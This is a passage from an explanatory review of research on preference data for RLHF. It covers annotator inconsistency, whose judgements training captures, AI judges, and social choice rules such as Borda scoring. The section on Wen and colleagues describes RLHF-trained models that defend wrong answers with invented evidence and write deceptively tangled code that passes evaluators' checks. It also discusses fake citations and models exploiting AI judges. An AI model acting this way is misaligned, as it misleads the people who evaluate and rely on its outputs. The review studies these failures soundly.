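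*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on stability. It showed 530 returning PRISM participants the descriptions of good AI behaviour that they had written about two years earlier. Although 92% agreed that the description still reflected their preferences, 47% chose to edit it, usually only a little. Agreeing with one's own words is an easy test, particularly when they describe broad qualities. In a harder test, each participant talked to four anonymous models, then ranked them and rated them from 0 to 100. The ranking and the ratings put the same model first in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. So people did have preferences, but in nearly a third of trials the favourite depended on how the researchers asked. This looks more like Slovic's constructed preferences than Converse's non-attitudes, although ties in the ratings may explain some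 of the mismatches.

### Do inconsistent annotators judge harm more leniently?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that unreliable ratings don't cancel out, because they aren't spread evenly around everyone else's. In PluriHarms, annotators with above-average inconsistency gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the rest, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. If this is right, counting everyone equally makes the combined judgement more permissive.

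The measure behind this result is different from the 15-point test. Language models first sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator and theme, Ghafouri and colleagues then calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's scores within the theme / expected variance of the same number of that annotator's scores picked at random.

A ratio of 1 means that an annotator's scores vary as much within a theme as they do across unrelated prompts. Most annotators had a ratio below 1. But a theme contains prompts of very different severity, because Li and colleagues set out to include every level of harm. An annotator who carefully distinguishes a mild privacy question from a serious one will have a high variance within the theme, which Ghafouri and colleagues will count as inconsistency.

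The top of the scale creates a further problem, because a strict annotator soon runs out of room. Suppose two people rate six prompts, three of them harmless and three on one harmful theme. They agree about the harmless prompts, but the strict one scores everything in the theme 40 points higher, up to the limit of 100:

| Annotator | Harmless prompts | Prompts on the theme | Average score | Inconsistency ratio |
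|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0, 0, 0 | 20, 60, 100 | 30 | 0.93 |
| Strict | 0, 0, 0 | 60, 100, 100 | 43 | 0.22 |

Both annotators could give exactly the same scores every time, yet the lenient one would look four times as inconsistent. Dividing by the annotator's own variance corrects for people who use only a narrow part of the scale throughout, but not for scores that bunch near the top of the scale on a harmful theme. On mild themes the effect can run the other way, because a lenient annotator's scores bunch near zero. It is therefore hard to say how much of the −0.65 correlation comes from the limits of the scale. Recalculating it without the themes where scores cluster near 0 or 100 would help settle this.

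Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They drew samples of five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. According to their appendix, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they used only the more consistent half of the annotators, and for another 11 when they used only the less consistent half. The 17 prompts would be 11% of the 150 in PluriHarms. The two counts together would be 18.7%, so the published figure may combine them.

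Removing half of the annotators for any reason would probably change some verdicts, because PluriHarms consists largely of borderline prompts. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many changes are due to inconsistency. If the consistent annotators are also the strict ones, the changes may be due more to strictness than to reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a reward model or a language model on the filtered ratings, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one.

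### Noise, inattention and models that work anyway

One reply is that reward modelling already allows for error, because the Bradley–Terry model includes a parameter for choice sharpness, η. On this view, a person with no preference in a comparison has an η of zero for that comparison.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this covers only random errors. Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators have a preference, 48 for answer A and 12 for answer B, and the other 40 have none. If those 40 choose at random, A still wins by about 68 to 32. The fitted score gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75 but keeps the right sign. If all 40 instead pick the longer answer, and that is B, then B wins by 52 to 48. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that researchers could add such systematic errors to their noise models, and see the behavioural research as a guide to which ones to include.

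The most memorable examples seem to show the less harmful kind of inconsistency. Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for a greeting look like random noise, which would mostly average out in a large dataset. The reactor prompts are closer to a systematic effect, since the whole group's average changed with the wording. But they are also the pair that may really be different requests.

Inattention could also explain the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that Li and colleagues had excluded eight people who failed attention checks. The rest rated clearly harmful prompts 92 on average and clearly harmless ones 7. This rules out widespread carelessness, but three checks in a session that typically lasted 65 minutes can't catch every lapse. An isolated score of 0 for a dangerous request could easily be a slip.

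The differences between the equivalent pairs are more persuasive. The third pair is two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. Only 5% of annotators scored them more than 30 points apart, compared with 22% and 24% for the two technical pairs. Carelessness alone should have affected all three pairs about equally. Either people judge technical requests less consistently, perhaps because they can't tell how dangerous the information is, or they responded to differences in wording that the researchers thought unimportant.

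Models trained on such data still work well. Annotators strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, which would be very unlikely if most of the training data had been meaningless. To explain this, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the errors may be harmless in ordinary use, or that models learn the broad pattern despite them. They also raise the possibility that the people who evaluate models make the same errors as the people who supplied the training data. The InstructGPT result alone can't rule this out, because it also rests on annotators' preferences.

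### A second look at Anthropic's comparisons

PRISM and PluriHarms both record scores, while developers more often train on choices between two answers. For *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) had their own annotators judge a sample of the pairs in Anthropic-HH, a widely used public dataset that Anthropic released to help train helpful and harmless assistants. This gives some idea of why a recorded choice might be unreliable, though it doesn't test whether the original annotators would repeat their choices.

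They found six causes. Some labels looked like mistakes, and some questions were too subjective to judge without knowing more about the user. Annotators also applied different criteria, or shared a criterion but disagreed about how bad a fault had to be before it counted. The last two causes were pairs in which both answers were harmful and pairs in which both were wrong or irrelevant. Where the new annotators disagreed with one another, the main reasons were different thresholds (37%), different criteria (29%) and subjective questions (28%). Most of this disagreement therefore came from how people judged the answers rather than from mistakes.

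Plain mistakes can be hard to identify, however. In one example, a user says that board games are a great idea for a date and asks whether the assistant would recommend "any others". The original annotator chose an answer that stuck to board games over one that suggested activities such as dancing and hiking. Yeh and colleagues call this a clear error because they think the user wants other activities. But "others" could just as well mean other board games, which would make the original choice reasonable.

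Pairs with two bad answers are a simpler problem. Anthropic's annotators could not say that both answers were bad, so they had to pick one. If both answers explain how to cheat in an exam, the choice may depend on a trivial difference in wording, but the dataset still records one as preferred. Surveys without a "don't know" option have a similar problem, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding one can change the results dramatically. Preference datasets could likewise include "both are bad" and "can't judge" options.

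Measuring consistency properly would also be cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating at least 5% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. Researchers would choose the repeats in advance, so they would count stable ratings as well as unstable ones. They could then train one reward model on all the data and another without the least consistent ratings, and test which better predicts choices that people repeat on a second occasion.

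## Reliance on small groups of annotators

A retest can show that an annotator's judgement is stable, but not that it is correct or widely shared. Developers therefore need to know whose judgement they are collecting and what those people can judge. Groups do rate answers differently, although by less than the published percentages suggest. Hurried evaluators also miss many errors, but the best-known experiment on whether training makes this worse had serious faults.

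### InstructGPT's 40 contractors

Ouyang and colleagues found their roughly 40 annotators through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They designed the screening test to find people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at recognising harmful answers. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) that OpenAI also selected for agreement with its own researchers. The annotators came from several countries, but that adds less variety if they were all selected for agreeing with the same few researchers.

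Even a random sample of 40 annotators has a 45% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group, without the screening test, to see whether the model would also suit annotators who hadn't supplied its training data. These annotators agreed with one another in 77% of comparisons, slightly more often than the original team. But both groups came from the same suppliers, and over 96% of the project's data was in English, so this check couldn't show how well the model suited people outside that pool.

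Outsiders can raise these points only because OpenAI described its annotators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies out of 100 for openness, and one criterion covers the instructions companies give to data workers. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues had changed many of the criteria and added new companies, which may explain part of the fall, but they also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they once made public.

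Some developers may have no annotators to describe. For the 2024 edition of the index, several companies said they used no human labour to create training data. Others, including Anthropic, still pay people to select preferred answers.

### Ratings from 1,095 people in two countries

Whether a small group of annotators is a problem depends on how much other people would have disagreed with them. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) measured this with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. All the prompts concerned gender. The researchers generated the answers with a model that had no safety filtering, so that some would be offensive. For some answers, they told the model to respond as, for example, a Republican voter or an empathetic person.

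Each participant rated five answers, which makes 27,375 ratings in all. On a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", they judged whether an answer showed each of five qualities:

- Toxicity: rude, disrespectful or threatening language, or attacks on particular groups.
- Emotional awareness: recognising the user's emotions and taking them into account.
- Sensitivity and openness: responding in a thoughtful and encouraging way.
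- Helpfulness: being clear, complete and relevant.
- Stereotypical bias: assuming things about people's abilities or interests because of their gender.

About three people rated each answer, and in 85% of cases they didn't all give the same rating. This overstates the conflict, because "agree" and "strongly agree" count as different ratings. By comparison, three people choosing at random would fail to match 96% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha is a better measure because, like kappa, it corrects for chance agreement. For toxicity, it was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each of the groups that Ali and colleagues later compared. Women disagreed with each other about as much as men did, so a developer can't get a single female view by hiring a few women.

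Ali and colleagues report that men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. This percentage is easy to misread because it comes from an odds ratio of 0.82, and odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If women had a 50% chance of rating an answer as toxic, their odds would be 1. Men's odds would then be 0.82, which is a 45% chance, or five percentage points lower.

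The table lists every statistically significant difference, using the odds ratios from the extended version of *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025). The last column converts these ratios by assuming that half of the comparison group agreed that an answer had the quality.

| Group | Comparison group | Quality | Odds ratio | Share of the group agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
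| Men | Women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 | 56% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 56% |
| Black participants | White participants | Sensitivity | 1.58 | 61% |
| Black participants | White participants | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 59% |
| Ages 51–60 | Ages 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 | 37% |

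Most of these differences are probably real. Ali and colleagues estimated 70 of them and found seven with p-values of 0.01 or lower, when chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities, and neither politics nor race made a significant difference to ratings of toxicity. But a study of answers about gender is unusually likely to find a gap between men and women, so the gap may be smaller on other subjects.

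### Models trained on each group's ratings

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train models on one group's ratings at a time, keeping the number of ratings equal within each comparison. They repeated this with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results from 0 to 1.

Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher for models trained on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher for models trained on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. The ratings affected only the quality they measured. For instance, models trained on women's toxicity ratings were as emotionally aware as models trained on men's.

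Ali and colleagues describe the higher scores as improvements, but this description depends on accepting GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Conservative and Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the original answers than liberal and White participants did, so the groups may understand emotional awareness differently. A model trained on ratings from conservative or Black participants could be better by those participants' standards even if GPT-4o-mini scored it lower. To find out, researchers would have to ask people from each group to rate the trained models.

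The groups were also small. Only 138 participants were Black, so the comparison by race can have used at most 690 ratings from each group. Pooling the results of seven models shows that the effect doesn't depend on a particular model, but it doesn't make up for the small groups, because all seven models learned from the same ratings. Ratings from another 138 people might have produced a different effect.

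How the researchers used the ratings made more difference than who provided them. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity compared with a model without such training.

| What Ali and colleagues varied | Version | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Five points | 0.242 |
| | Three points | 0.225 |
| | Two points | 0.198 |
| Treatment of disagreement | Keep every rating | 0.242 |
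| | Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| | Majority vote | 0.158 |
| | Use only the first person's rating | 0.146 |
| | Keep only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

In a study by Ali and colleagues, a five-point scale reduced toxicity 22% more than a two-point scale. They created the two-point ratings by converting the five-point ratings and dropping the neutral ones, so the result shows the effect of discarding information. People given only two options from the start might have thought about their answers differently.

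Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views. The amount of data could be a simpler explanation, since a majority vote turns about three ratings into one. The smaller amount of data must explain most of the poor result for unanimous ratings, because people were unanimous on only about 15% of the answers. But it can't be the full explanation, because averaging also leaves one rating per answer and did almost as well as keeping them all.

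Majority voting may have done poorly because there were too few voters. When three people choose from five options, all three often choose differently, and Ali and colleagues broke such ties at random. This would explain why a majority vote did hardly better than one person's rating. Averaging "disagree", "neutral" and "agree" at least gives a sensible summary. The experiment therefore gives developers a good reason not to take majority votes among three people, but it doesn't show that the lost information came from minority groups.

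### How much room written rules leave

Annotators also differ because their instructions leave some decisions to them. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they feel tired and can't concentrate. One answer lists the possible illnesses accurately, and another is vaguer but less frightening. An annotator told to value both accuracy and reassurance still has to decide which matters more here.

Buyl and colleagues call annotators' freedom to weigh principles against each other "alignment discretion", by analogy with the discretion of judges. But judges usually give reasons for their decisions, and a higher court can overrule them. An annotator's choice enters the dataset without an explanation, and a model may then apply it in millions of conversations.

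To measure this freedom, Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "protect free speech", from a project called Collective Constitutional AI. They applied these to two public datasets of human choices: the harmlessness part of Anthropic-HH, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a similar collection from Peking University. For each pair of answers, they asked GPT-4o which answer followed a given principle better, and allowed it to choose neither. They repeated the question for every principle and sorted the pairs into three categories:

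- Consensus: at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
- Conflict: two or more principles favour different answers.
- Indifference: no principle favours either answer.

The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. For each pair of conflicting principles c and d, Buyl and colleagues calculated

supremacy of c over d = conflicts in which people chose the answer that c favours / all conflicts between c and d.

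They then applied the Bradley–Terry formula to principles instead of answers to give each principle a priority weight. The more one principle's weight exceeds another's, the more often people side with it when the two conflict. In Anthropic-HH, the principles against conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty had the highest weights. "Be helpful", "be obedient" and "protect free speech" had low ones, as one would expect in data that Anthropic collected to make models harmless. No principle won every conflict. Individual annotators may still have been consistent, because the method treats everyone who contributed to a dataset as a single annotator, and people with firm but different priorities would produce the same pattern.

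Buyl and colleagues were more worried about the pairs without a conflict. When the principles agreed on an answer, annotators still chose the other one in 29% of cases in Anthropic-HH and 14% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. The figures are better evidence that people weigh things the 21 principles leave out than that they choose without reasons. The annotators had never seen the principles, and Anthropic had largely left its workers to decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The principles also count as agreeing when only one favors an answer and the other 20 are indifferent. And GPT-4o, which can misjudge an answer, decided which one each principle favored.

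Developers can reduce this freedom by ranking their principles. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models. An annotator following these instructions could therefore prefer one of two answers during training and the other during evaluation. A reward model trained on the training choices would learn to prioritize helpfulness, which OpenAI didn't consider the most important principle. Ouyang and colleagues disclosed this and left the harder design decisions to later work.

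### Whether evaluators notice wrong answers

An annotator with the right priorities may still miss that an answer is false. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether preference training makes such failures more common. They compared each of two small models before and after training, on tasks with known correct answers.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and wrote an argument for its choice. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, the word pieces that language models process. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could consult the text and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test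 cases. Evaluators earned more money for correct decisions. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training, and nobody saw the same question twice.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They had too little human data to train a reward model for programming. They noticed that people usually wrote only two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

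| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved of the trained models more often, although the models were hardly any more accurate. In the first row, the evaluators' final error rate is higher than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. They were still trying, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones.

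Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, it argued consistently and supported wrong answers with convincing but invented evidence. The trained programming model wrote tangled programs that could pass every test an evaluator thought of and still be wrong. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and the models' mistakes misled people far less often.

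### The dispute over the experiment

Wen and colleagues presented their results as a natural consequence of standard RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and disagreed. They had wanted to extend the experiment, but noticed that their trained models answered about 98% of questions with the same letter, A or B.

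The code cut each text to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Using GPT-4o, Chandna and colleagues found that 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from what remained. The reward models saw only the question, the two answers and the argument, and none of the text. A model without the text it needs can't learn to answer correctly, and a reward model that can't check the facts can reward an argument only for how convincing it sounds. Wen and colleagues didn't mention either restriction in their paper.

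Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. They switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full text. This time, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

They conclude that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, but their own follow-up test contradicts this. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as the reward rose. By their definition, the reward hacking was gone even without the text, so the newer model or the reasoning step must have helped eliminate it. They also didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. A model whose accuracy stays at chance could still become more persuasive, which Wen and colleagues had measured in people.

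Wen and colleagues defend both restrictions in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argue that truncation is common in popular training software and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may not be able to avoid it. They say they withheld the text from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. Many real evaluators are in that position, which is a reason to study a deliberately weakened setup, but readers of the original paper had no way of knowing that the setup had been weakened.

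The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to read. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but they didn't rerun the experiment. The experiment's main limitation is that the reward came from two automatic tests that imitated human checking, so it isn't direct evidence about training on people's preferences.

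The measurements of the human evaluators are still valid, and they show that people with three or ten minutes accepted more wrong outputs after the model was trained. The experiment shows what can happen when neither the model nor its judge has the information to tell correct outputs from wrong ones, but it doesn't reliably estimate how often ordinary preference training has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

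*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (November 2026) treats the paper by Wen and colleagues as the closest earlier result. An invented citation makes an answer look well sourced until somebody checks it. The study also relies on another of their findings, about probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. One probe was almost perfect at detecting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model. That model may have represented its errors in a way the probe couldn't read, or it may not have represented them as errors at all.

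### Replacing annotators with rules and an AI judge

The main proposed remedy is AI feedback. Developers write down principles and have a language model compare answers according to them, as Anthropic did in Constitutional AI. They then train on the model's choices instead of annotators'.

Using an AI judge removes some of these problems completely. A developer doesn't have to recruit and train hundreds of people, or ask them to read abusive material. The judge doesn't get tired, and it can read a long text in seconds. The corrected reading experiment shows the benefit, because an automatic judge with access to the full text guided a model to 72% accuracy. Nobody had to read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, though people still supplied the judge's standards, because it had learned from ordinary users' preferences.

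People still choose the principles, and a smaller group may make that choice. Ali and colleagues object that Constitutional AI bypasses disagreement among people by fixing the principles in advance. Writing principles down also doesn't settle conflicts between them. In an earlier public explanation of its method, Anthropic said that the model used one principle from the list each time it compared two answers. If every principle is equally likely to be selected, a list with three principles against prejudice and one protecting free speech leads the model to apply a principle against prejudice three times as often, on average, as the one protecting free speech. The wording and length of the list then set priorities that nobody may have chosen deliberately.

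Where the principles give no clear answer, the choice depends on the judging model. Buyl and colleagues tested how closely such choices match people's. They ranked the 21 principles by the weight each judge gave them, then counted the pairs that the human ranking put in a different order. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about 50% of pairs.

| Judge | Different order from people, Anthropic-HH | Different order from people, PKU-SafeRLHF |
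|---|---|---|
| Reward model built on Llama-3 8B and trained on the dataset | 14% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 16% |

The reward models had learned people's priorities fairly well from their choices. The three general-purpose models differed more from the annotators but tended to resemble one another, and all gave high priority to democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views. These models are now old, and newer ones may have other priorities. A developer who replaces many annotators with one judge will in any case lose the record of how much people disagree, and the data will look more consistent than public opinion is.

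Consistency can also be misleading when a model's choices are checked against its own judgments. GPT-4o went against the agreed principles in less than 1% of cases, compared with 29% for people in Anthropic-HH, but GPT-4o's judgments had also determined what each principle required. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no such advantage, went against the principles in 9% of cases. Buyl and colleagues also let the models decline to choose and counted only the pairs on which they made a choice, while the annotators' choices included close calls.

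Models can also learn to exploit an AI judge. By August 2026 this was its own research topic, as in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

An AI judge's scores need to be checked against human ratings, and this check can rely on very few people. Ali and colleagues trained models on different groups' ratings and used GPT-4o-mini to score all of them. To validate its scores, two experts rated 50 answers, and their ratings matched GPT-4o-mini's 85% of the time.

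## How training combines conflicting preferences

A developer who hires a larger and more representative group of annotators will probably record more disagreement, but the reward model still has to give each answer a single score. Fitting that score is a form of aggregation, which means combining many people's preferences into one score or choice. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of aggregation, developed around elections, and Halpern and colleagues survey its implications for alignment. Researchers designed preference training as a statistical method, but under ideal conditions it follows a voting rule from the eighteenth century.

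### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The most famous result in social choice theory dates from 1951. The economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. As Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, he set four conditions:

- The rule works for any rankings that people might have.
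- The collective ranking is consistent, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- If everyone ranks A above B, the collective ranking does too (unanimity).
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how people rank A against B, and not on what they think of C (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship meets all four, meaning that one person's preference between any two options always prevails.

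In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applied Arrow's theorem and a related one by Amartya Sen to RLHF, and concluded that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible". Arrow's theorem doesn't support such a strong claim. It shows that every rule except dictatorship breaks a condition for some set of rankings, but not that this happens often or does much harm. The usual response is to give up independence, which leaves many rules to choose from, but these can disagree. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which three established rules each put a different option first.

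Sen's theorem shows that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences and also let at least two people each decide a private matter. In Mishra's example, two evaluators rank three statements about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it is not fascist (2) and that its agenda is complicated (3). The first evaluator's order is 3, 1, 2 and the second's is 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that respecting their private preferences puts 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, and that this conflicts with unanimity. But statement 2 satisfies every condition, because it is the second evaluator's favourite and so no alternative is better for both. Sen's theorem is still correct, but it applies when everyone has to live with the same choice, and a chatbot can give different people different answers.

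Part of Arrow's result carries over to reward models. Scores always produce a consistent ranking, and standard training gives no annotator special authority, so for some preferences a reward model must violate either unanimity or independence. Other parts fit badly, because Arrow's voters rank every option, while annotators compare a few answers out of a practically unlimited number and the reward model has to generalise to the rest. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) warns that such differences prevent well-known results from applying directly. A language model also needs a probability for each answer, not only a ranking. Finally, Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only the order of people's preferences, so it would not apply to a method that also measured their strength.

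### Why reward models rank answers by Borda score

A Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers exactly by their Borda scores if it can give each answer any score, regardless of the others' scores, and the developer knows what share of people prefer each answer in every pair. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another candidate answer chosen at random.

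The proof is short. Suppose the developer raises the score of answer y slightly. This improves the fit if y wins more comparisons than the model predicts, and worsens it if y wins fewer. At the best fit, no such change helps, so for every answer y

average over z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))) = average over z of P(people prefer y to z),

where z is drawn from the answers that annotators compared. The right-hand side is the Borda score of y. The left-hand side is the same function of r(y) for every answer, and it rises whenever r(y) rises. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

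Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated the result for RLHF in 2023, and recent papers usually cite their version.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the rule with five people and three colours. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins seven of its ten comparisons, blue six and green two, so red comes first even though three of the five people like blue best. If green were not an option, blue would beat red by three votes to two. Adding green reverses the order of red and blue, which violates independence, as one would expect from Arrow's theorem.

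*Jackpot!* calls this result counterintuitive, but whether it is a mistake depends on how strongly people prefer one colour to another. Suppose everyone values their favourite colour at 1 and their least favourite at 0. If a second choice is worth 0.9, red is worth 0.94 on average and blue only 0.60, so red is clearly better. If a second choice is worth 0.1, red falls to 0.46 and blue is better, even though the rankings are the same.

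Borda scores favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Critics have long complained that Borda scoring rewards blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may be one reason, in addition to deliberate safety training, why some chatbots sound like "the safe average". This effect would be hard to separate from annotators' own preference for cautious answers.

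### What changes with majority votes

Developers sometimes collect several labels for a comparison and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues cite several prominent projects that did this before fitting the reward model. Each answer's share of the votes in a comparison then becomes 0 or 1, and the reward model ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. In the example, blue wins both of its contests, red wins one and green wins none, so blue comes first. If an answer beats every other answer in a majority vote, the Copeland rule always ranks it first, while the Borda rule may not. But the Copeland rule ignores the size of each majority, so a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% majority.

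In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain why RLHF works well despite breaking many conditions from social choice theory. Most comparisons have only one label, so the recorded preference is all or nothing. They prove that a reward model trained on such labels gives the highest score to any answer that wins all its recorded comparisons.

But when only one annotator labels a comparison, their choice may not match the majority preference. In the colour example, a randomly chosen person would pick red over blue 40% of the time, and a majority vote among three people drawn at random from a large population with the same split would still favour red about 35% of the time. Real reward models also generalise across similar comparisons labelled by different people, which probably brings back some of the averaging that the theorem leaves out.

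### How a mild majority outvotes a strong minority

Both rules can choose badly when one group cares much more than another. Suppose people value two answers as follows:

| Group | Share of people | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild majority | 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Strong minority | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.36 | 0.70 |

B is almost twice as valuable on average. But with a choice sharpness of η = 20, people in the majority pick A about 88% of the time, and people in the minority almost never do. A therefore wins about 53% of all comparisons (0.6 × 88%), and a Bradley–Terry reward model scores it about 0.11 higher than B. If the base model gave the two answers equally often, training with an optimisation strength of β = 10 would raise A's share to 76%. With no penalty for moving away from the base model, training would push A's share towards 100% and deliver about half of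 the available benefit.

At η = 5, people in the majority pick A only 62% of the time, while the minority still picks B 99% of the time, so B now wins about 62% of comparisons. B wins until η reaches about 16, and A wins above that. Less reliable choices lead to a better outcome here because they reflect how strongly people prefer an option. People who barely prefer A pick it only a little more often than B, while people who strongly prefer B pick it nearly every time. A minority member's preference is ten times as strong as a majority member's, and it shifts the result four times as much at η = 5 but only 1.3 times as much at η = 20.

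More data of the same kind wouldn't solve this. At η = 20, a population in which everyone valued A just 0.006 more than B would also choose A about 53% of the time. That population would produce the same comparisons as the one in the table, even though A is the better answer for the first and B is better for the second. Halpern and colleagues show that this ambiguity exists unless the chance of choosing an answer rises linearly with the difference in value, which it doesn't in the Bradley–Terry model.

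*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes the same problem in terms of weights. It assumes that how much a person values an answer depends linearly on the answer's features, and that the differences between compared answers follow a normal distribution. The fitted reward is then a weighted average of people's preferences, with less weight on people whose choices are more predictable. The lower weight only cancels out the greater strength of these people's preferences, so each of them still has one full vote, like the 40% in the example, but no more than one. The paper's conclusion that training ignores the people who care most therefore goes too far, even under its own assumptions.

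### Near-duplicate answers

Borda scores also depend on which answers the annotators compared. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the general problem with an example of a group choosing between two restaurants. If 52% of the group prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Indian one, the Chinese restaurant wins. But if its two floors are listed as separate options and its supporters split evenly, each floor gets 26% of first choices and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. That vote counts only first choices, but the Borda rule is also sensitive to near-duplicates.

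In the colour example, suppose red and blue each make up 45% of the answers in the comparison data and green makes up 10%. If a comparison between identical answers counts as half a win, blue has a Borda score of 55.5% and red has 50.5%. Now suppose the model writes more versions of green, until green makes up 40% of the data and the others 30% each. Red rises to 67% and blue to 57%, so red takes the lead even though nobody's preferences have changed.

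Language models often produce near-duplicate answers, since they can word one answer in many ways. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proved that standard reward models are not robust to near-duplicates, and they proposed a correction, which Halpern and colleagues describe. The correction weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closest to it, so answers in a crowded region count for less. With these weights, adding a close paraphrase barely changes the scores. But a developer still has to decide how to measure similarity, and a measure that treats "take the medicine" and "don't take the medicine" as neighbours would wrongly discount them as near-duplicates.

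### When a reward model contradicts everyone

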